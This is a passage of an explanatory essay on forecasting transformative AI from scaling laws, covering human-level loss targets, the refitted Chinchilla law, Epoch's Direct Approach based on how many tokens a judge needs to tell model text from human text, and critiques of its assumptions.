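The last row is probably the realistic one. The Chinchilla floors of 1.69 and 1.82 come from different text and a different tokenizer, but they are about twice the target of 0.86 nats per token. At 4.3 characters per token, the target is 0.29 bits per character, about half of Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. If the target is below the entropy of the text, no model can reach it, and it can't be a person's loss either.

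### Changing the assumed human loss

The guess that GPT-3 has twice a person's error is based on perplexities from two tests. On a collection of newspaper sentences, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43, compared with the extrapolated human figure of 12. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with a few, compared with a human figure of 1 to 2 that OpenAI gave without a source.

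But halving GPT-3's perplexity would lower its loss by ln 2 (0.69 nats), not by half, which brings it to 1.04. Reaching that loss on the same trend line takes 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, about a fiftieth of Gwern's answer.

LAMBADA is also a poor guide to how fast the loss on web text will fall. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss on LAMBADA halved, from 2.15 nats (a perplexity of 8.6) to 1.10. The loss on web text fell by only 25%, from 2.30 nats (a perplexity of about 10) to 1.73. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says GPT-3 halved the loss on web text too, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats.

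Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, which is 2.09 nats per token at 4.3 characters per token. GPT-3's loss was already lower than that. In the online discussion *Where is human level on text prediction*, one participant guessed that human level was 0.8 to 1.0 bits per character, put GPT-3 at 0.62, and concluded that it was already well past human level. Others, including Gwern, thought GPT-3 was still clearly behind people.

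| Assumed human loss | Nats per token | Compute on the GPT-3 trend line, in multiples of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of GPT-3's loss | 0.86 | 2.2 million |
| Loss at half of GPT-3's perplexity | 1.04 | 42,000 |
| Perplexity of 12 per word, at 1.4 tokens per word | 1.77 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 bits per character | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 bits per character | 2.38 | 0.001 |

The answers all use the same curve, but they range from two million times GPT-3's compute to a thousandth of it. The lower three rows mix different kinds of text, so their multiples are only rough. Still, the experiments in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* are strong evidence for a multiple below one, because people did worse than models far smaller than GPT-3.

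The person who started the discussion worried that a model might need human-level intelligence to predict web text as well as a person does, in which case the scaling curve could be used to predict when such a model would arrive. If GPT-3 had already passed people at prediction while failing at much else, that idea was wrong, and the questioner said this would lengthen their forecast of the time until human-level AI. Gwern's 0.86 could still be useful as a guess at the loss of a much more capable model, but it would need some justification other than how well people predict text.

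### What moves the curve itself

These calculations all assume that developers keep training the same kind of model, in the same way, on an unlimited supply of the same kind of text. Changing the model, the training method or the data can shift the whole loss curve, including the irreducible loss.

Better algorithms are the most familiar example. Suppose a new method reaches every loss with half the compute. On the refitted frontier, this lowers K by 12% and leaves γ and E unchanged, so the forecaster can halve the required compute. If better methods halved the required compute every 16 months, it would fall by a factor of about 13 in five years. This factor is much smaller than the 630-fold disagreement between the two fits at a loss of 1.85. Such gains also can't reach a target below E, which would require a change that lowers E itself, such as a longer context window or a different architecture.

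Raising the exponent γ saves a larger fraction of the compute when the target loss is lower. Suppose a new method matches the refitted frontier's loss at 10²⁰ operations but raises γ from 0.178 to 0.190. An experiment at 10²⁰ operations alone would show no improvement, but the method would reduce the compute needed for a loss of 2.00 by about 40% and for a loss of 1.85 by about two-thirds.

Limited data, by contrast, raises the compute needed. The frontier assumes that a developer can always get the optimal amount of text, and every run that Hoffmann and colleagues used made less than one full pass through its data. If the supply runs out at D tokens, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model. With 15 trillion tokens, the refit puts this limit at 1.849. A target of 1.85 is then barely possible, and would take a model with about 10¹⁶ parameters and about 10³⁰ operations,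 hundreds of times the compute on the frontier. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but Zhao and Ren cite experiments in which each further pass helped less. A forecaster who counts repeated tokens as new ones will therefore underestimate the compute.

Developers may also leave the frontier on purpose, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text than a model of that size would get on the frontier. Zhao and Ren cite the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. With the refitted values, a model on the frontier would reach the same predicted loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would have 34 billion parameters and take about four times as much compute to run. The frontier therefore gives the minimum training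 compute for a target loss, and a company may use several times more.

The frontier may also curve, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that at their largest compute budgets the best model size grew more slowly than a power law predicts. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and the earlier model Gopher, and none at intermediate scales to test the curve.

Finally, a compute estimate applies only to a target loss measured on the same mix of text as the runs used in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 web pages and on computer code from GitHub. In both cases the best model size and amount of text still grew in about equal proportion, but this does not show whether the floors are equal. Code is much easier to predict than prose, so adding more of it lowers the average loss even if the model gets no better at either. Suppose a model has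 a loss of 1.90 nats per token on prose and 1.00 on code. Raising the share of code in the test text from 5% to 15% lowers the average by 0.09 nats, which is more than the distance between a loss of 1.90 and the floor on the refit.

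## Setting the target by indistinguishability from human text

Barnett and Besiroglu set a loss target for human-level writing by asking how much of a model's text a reader needs to see before she can tell that a person didn't write it, then converting that amount into a loss. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the work, calls this method the Direct Approach. People's own loss at predicting text can't serve as the target, because models that write badly still predict text better than people do.

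The method treats E in the Chinchilla law as the entropy of human text. The target is slightly above E because reaching E would take infinite compute. The size of the gap depends on the length of text that should fool the judge.

### How many tokens an ideal judge needs

If E is the entropy, the reducible loss L − E is the KL divergence from the human writers' probabilities to the model's. It also measures how quickly a reader can collect evidence about who wrote a text. An ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities would add ln(p/q) to a running total for each token, where p is the human probability of that token and q is the model's. A positive total favours a human author.

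In the earlier "tea or coffee" example, a model gives each word 0.5, but writers choose "tea" three times in four. Reading "tea" adds 0.41 to the total, and reading "coffee" subtracts 0.69. At each such position, the total rises by an average of 0.13 (the KL divergence) if a person wrote the text and falls by an average of 0.14 if the model wrote it.

The judge starts with even odds and stops when she is 90% sure either way. That means odds of 9 to 1, or a total of plus or minus ln 9, which is 2.20. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test, and Abraham Wald studied it in the 1940s. If she stops right at the threshold, she is correct nine times in ten, so the total ends on average at 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 in the correct direction. Dividing by the average gain per token gives

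tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

In the example, she needs about 13 such positions. With the refitted values, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.16 nats, so an ideal judge would recognise its text after about 11 tokens. Requiring 99% confidence raises 1.76 to 4.50. No other method reaches the same accuracy with fewer tokens on average.

The calculation so far assumes that each token is drawn independently, which is false for text. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as stationary (its statistics stay the same throughout) and ergodic (a long enough sample shows all its typical behaviour). A theorem then guarantees that the evidence per token approaches the KL divergence as the text gets longer. They acknowledge that real language meets neither condition. The theorem also concerns very long texts, while the ideal judge often stops after a few hundred tokens, so the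 formula is an approximation at best.

### The slowdown factor

No human judge knows the exact probability of every token. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people draw the same conclusions as the ideal judge, only more slowly:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + (log Bayes factor) / slowdown

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the text is under one author than under the other. With a slowdown of 50, a person needs about 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu call the number of tokens a given judge needs the model's k-performance:

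k ≈ 1.76 × slowdown / (L − E)

They illustrate it with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, hardly any game is long enough for the grandmaster to identify the program, so it probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster.

They also consider a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence but weighs that part correctly, like someone who looks for odd details in a generated picture and ignores the pixels. They treat a judge who notices one-fiftieth of the evidence as equivalent to one with a slowdown of 50. The two differ slightly, because the judge who notices little is right 90% of the time when she feels 90% sure, while the slow judge feels 90% sure only when the true odds are 9⁵⁰ to 1. The slow judge is therefore practically never wrong, and she needs about 25% more tokens than the formula gives.

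A person with such a record should notice how cautious she is. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, similarly objects to the slowdown model because judges could estimate their own slowdown and start updating faster. He suspects that people also make errors, taking evidence for one author as evidence for the other.

### A target of 10,000 tokens

Suppose a forecaster wants a model whose text a human judge must read for 10,000 tokens on average before she can identify it with 90% confidence. If the assumed slowdown is 50, the ideal judge would need 200 tokens, so the reducible loss has to be 1.76/200, or about 0.009 nats per token. Reaching that reducible loss on the compute-optimal frontier takes 7 × 10³² operations under the original Chinchilla fit and 6 × 10³⁰ under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

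The next table repeats the calculation for other slowdown factors.

| Slowdown | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Distance above E, nats per token | Operations, original fit | Operations, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.0004 | 8 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0018 | 2 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0088 | 7 × 10³² | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 250 | 40 | 0.044 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁶ |

A less perceptive judge makes the target easier because she accepts a model further from human writing. Only the ratio of tokens to slowdown matters, so doubling the required length has the same effect as halving the slowdown. Either change halves the permitted distance and multiplies the required compute by 88 on the original fit or 49 on the refit.

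With a slowdown of 50, the refit implies that reaching the target would take a model with about 290 trillion parameters trained on 3,500 trillion tokens. With the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1, the loss would stay at least 0.032 nats above E, so no model of any size would reach the target.

### Why the refit lowers the requirement

Reaching a fixed loss of 1.90 takes 21 times as much compute under the refit as under the original fit, but reaching the 10,000-token target takes less than a hundredth as much. This is because the refit's higher estimate of the irreducible loss, E, is closer to the fixed loss, whereas the 10,000-token target is E + 0.009 and rises with E, from 1.702 in the original fit to 1.826 in the refit. E therefore cancels out when calculating the compute needed for the 10,000-token target, and Epoch lists no value for it among the inputs to its forecasting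 model.

At the scales of the experiments, the refit has a smaller reducible loss than the original fit. Its exponents are also larger, so its curve approaches its irreducible loss faster.

A target defined this way is also less sensitive to the uncertainty in E. If E changes by its standard error of 0.03 while the loss and slope at 10²⁰ operations stay fixed, the exponent has to change too, and the compute needed for the 10,000-token target changes by a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. For a fixed loss of 1.85, the same shift in E makes the required compute range over a factor of more than a million.

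This advantage disappears when someone tries to check whether a model has reached the target. The distance of 0.009 nats is less than a third of the standard error of E. Suppose a developer measures a loss of 1.826, which is the target according to the refit. If the true floor is one standard error lower, the model is 0.039 nats above it, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need only about 2,300 tokens instead of 10,000. If the floor is one standard error higher, the measured loss is below it, which is impossible under the scaling law. Measuring the loss more precisely wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in E. The developer would have to give the model's text to judges.

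### Measuring human judges

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time by pressing a key, and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The experimenters would reward them for speed and for being right about 90% of the time, and give them plenty of practice. Comparing how many tokens the volunteers and an ideal judge needed would give the slowdown factor. Repeating the test with different models would show whether the factor is constant.

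However, the number of tokens the ideal judge needs depends on the KL divergence, so the experimenters still need E. If volunteers needed 560 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's text, the slowdown would be about 50 on the refit and 72 on the original fit. The experimenters could avoid needing E by having volunteers distinguish the outputs of two language models, since the probabilities of both are known exactly. But people might be quicker or slower at that than at recognising human writing.

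Without such data, Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* suggests estimating the slowdown from what current models can do. Someone who thinks that Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. Barnett extended the corresponding curves to the length of a scientific paper and concluded that 10⁴⁰ operations was a reasonable upper bound for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Barnett's central estimate was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations. This shortcut assumes that coherent text is hard to distinguish from a person's. Style can still reveal that a model wrote a coherent text, so a real judge might need fewer tokens than the shortcut implies.

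### The elicited ranges and the compute distribution

For their own estimate, Barnett and Besiroglu asked members of Epoch's team for both inputs and averaged the answers. They chose scientific papers as the text to imitate because a system that could automate science would probably be transformative. Epoch estimates that an average paper is about 5,600 tokens long.

| Input | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
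|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor | 9.85 | 53 | 289 |
| Tokens required | 3,129 | 21,000 | 141,714 |

Both distributions are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. The median number of tokens, calculated from the two percentiles, is nearly as many as four average papers contain.

If the two inputs vary independently and the scaling law is exactly right, these ranges give a median of 6 × 10³⁴ operations on the original fit, with the middle 70% running from 4 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10⁴¹. On the refit, the median is 3 × 10³², and the middle 70% runs from 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10³⁸. The results are this spread out, even though each input spans a factor of only 30 to 45, because compute rises with roughly the sixth power of the inputs' ratio.

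Barnett and Besiroglu developed the method partly because they were dissatisfied with Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast based on comparisons with the brain and evolution. They criticise its compute distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but on the original fit, the middle 80% of their own distribution spans about 18, even without any uncertainty in the scaling law. Their method does have fewer inputs, and experiments could narrow the uncertainty in the slowdown factor. They also suggest testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, by comparing its predicted upper bound with the compute that programs needed.

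The distribution gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used. With the inputs above, about 8% falls below 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. A reader of Barnett's post noticed that an early version gave a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed and only an 11% chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett replied that 12% wasn't bad for a model that hadn't yet been adjusted for the fact that transformative AI didn't exist.

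In the published report, Barnett and Besiroglu correct for this by assuming that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that increases with the size of training runs, and updating that rate on the years in which it didn't arrive. Just deleting everything below 10²⁵ would leave a sudden jump at that point, but a failure at 10²⁵ should also make success at slightly higher amounts less likely. They admit they had no principled way to choose the correction's form.

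### From compute to dates

Epoch's interactive model, released in May 2023, uses the distribution over required compute to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. For each future year, it projects how much developers will spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed. In the model, transformative AI arrives once the available compute, adjusted for algorithmic progress, exceeds the requirement.

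In July 2023, Epoch added an adjustment because the requirement is meant as an upper bound. The adjustment shrinks the gap between each requirement and 10²⁵ operations to five-sevenths of its size in orders of magnitude, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰ and 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. The fraction is a judgment about how far the bound exceeds the true requirement, which nobody has measured.

The model treats A, B, α and β as varying independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent. Raising β alone from 0.28 to 0.33 cuts the compute needed for the 10,000-token target almost 500-fold. Varying β alone exaggerates the uncertainty, because B would also change in a real fit. Epoch also lists A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues published 406.4. If the calculation uses the lower value, the compute requirement falls by a little more than half, which is a small error for this method.

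Epoch's own researchers produced the refit, but Epoch hasn't announced a version of the model that uses it. The model's changelog ends in March 2024, before the replication appeared. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, reported in May 2024 that Epoch intended to update the model. In the meantime, Convergence Analysis put the refitted values into the Python notebook that accompanies Barnett and Besiroglu's report, and the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ operations to 10³⁴, or to 10³³ with the five outliers included.

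Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the interactive model's output from 2023. The table compares that output with those of later versions and the notebook.

| Calculation | Scaling law | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive model in 2023, from Hadshar | original | – | 70% | 80% | 2036 |
| Interactive model in May 2024, from Convergence Analysis | original | 42% | 71% | 79% | 2033 |
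| Interactive model, Epoch's latest output | original | 57% | 85% | 91% | 2029 |
| Notebook | original | 10% | 43% | 83% | 2054 |
| Notebook | refit | 19% | 62% | 89% | 2044 |
| Notebook | refit with outliers | 24% | 69% | 91% | 2040 |

The notebook gives later dates than the interactive model even with the same scaling law. Convergence Analysis suspects that the two use different inputs and calculate the requirement differently, so it is more useful to compare the notebook's three rows with each other. In those rows, the refit makes the median 10 years earlier.

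The inputs for human judgment matter even more. When Convergence Analysis multiplied the required length by ten in the interactive model, the median moved from 2033 to 2057. When it assumed judges were only two to five times slower than ideal, the median moved to 2076.

The dates also depend on inputs unrelated to text. Hadshar replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median year moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts, and to 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Epoch describes the model's output as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not its researchers' overall view.

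### Whether E is the entropy of text

A commenter on Barnett's post argued that E need not be related to the entropy of natural text, because it is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit. Barnett agreed that the fitted E probably isn't the entropy, partly because the models' context windows are limited. But he didn't consider this a fundamental problem, because a sufficiently flexible family of models would approach the entropy.

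That defends the principle, but a small error in the entropy estimate can change the result a lot. Suppose the entropy is 0.01 nats below E. A model 0.009 above E then has a KL divergence of 0.019, and the judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 4,700 tokens instead of 10,000. Even with infinite compute, the KL divergence would stay at 0.01 and she would recognise the model's text after about 8,800 tokens, so no model of that family would reach the target.

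Other evidence is consistent with a gap of 0.01 nats or more between E and the entropy. Lengthening the context window from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens can lower the average loss by several times that amount. So the method still depends on E matching the entropy to within a few thousandths of a nat, even though the fitted value of E cancels out of the compute calculation.

Sempere calls E a dangling parameter because researchers can only estimate it together with the other four constants. He has no strong view on whether scaling laws overfit past data, but expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether they will continue to hold. Under the refit, the 10,000-token target requires two billion times the largest fixed compute budget in the Chinchilla experiments, and more than 200 billion times that budget under the original fit. Barnett lists this extrapolation among the method's weaknesses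 and says he wouldn't put too much trust in the Chinchilla law.

### Whether indistinguishable means competent

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if nobody can tell its work from theirs. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can play Go better than any person and still be easy to recognise, and a model could do useful research in a style that nobody would mistake for a scientist's. Developers can also train models for results instead of imitation. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed for this level of competence, and Barnett concedes that the bound may be so far above the true amount that the method is fairly useless.

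The bound is also soft because meeting the target only means fooling a particular judge, which at a slowdown of 50 misses nearly all the evidence. Over 10,000 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.0088 nats adds up to 88 nats, enough for 12 places where any scientist would be certain of the next token and the model gives it a probability of only 0.001, at 6.9 nats each. A paper with a dozen such errors could be worthless. But the 88 nats could also come entirely from slight differences in word choice, which wouldn't matter, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

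Real judges would probably notice the blunders, but then the slowdown formula is wrong, because it assumes that evidence arrives in small steps, so that the judge stops close to her threshold. Sempere points out that this assumption fails if a model's output is nearly perfect apart from rare, obvious mistakes, such as badly drawn hands in generated pictures. Suppose a model matches human writing exactly except for one absurd token in every thousand. This adds only 0.001 nats to its loss, so with a slowdown of 50 the formula predicts that a person needs 88,000 tokens to recognise it. She would actually recognise it at the first absurd token, after about 1,000. Sempere doubted that the assumption would introduce much error, but here it makes the prediction almost 90 times too high.

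The loss is a poor guide to such mistakes because developers measure it on human text, where absurd tokens never appear, so it reflects only the small amount of probability the model wasted on them. A judge reading the model's own text sees those tokens. The evidence per token then depends on the KL divergence in the other direction, from the model to the human writers, which the training loss doesn't measure. The two divergences are nearly equal when all the differences in probability are small, but they can differ greatly when the model writes things no person would.

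### Whether web text stands in for science

The Chinchilla law describes loss on a mixture of mostly web pages and books, but the target concerns scientific papers. Commenters on Barnett's post pointed out that losses differ between kinds of text, and that scaling laws probably do too. One added that training on more text unrelated to science could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science. Barnett agreed that the method needs scaling data from scientific text, and said he used the Chinchilla law only because nothing better was available.

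Another objection was that an important paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model that reproduces the statistics of existing papers may only rearrange what is known. Barnett replied that he wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, not to copy a particular collection, and noted that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems. Sempere raises a related doubt about ergodicity, since papers reporting new discoveries may not follow the statistics of earlier text.

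A paper is also only the last step of research. One commenter observed that a short equation can take a great deal of thought to find, so the length of the finished text may understate the length of the reasoning. Another noted that most science requires observing the world, and expected existing text to be enough to predict only some experimental results. Barnett accepted that it was questionable to assume good reasoning alone would quickly transform science or the economy.

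Sempere still found the approach elegant and recommended publishing the report. He described its result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing and the simplifying assumptions introducing little error. Barnett wrote that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought the existing alternatives were probably worse.
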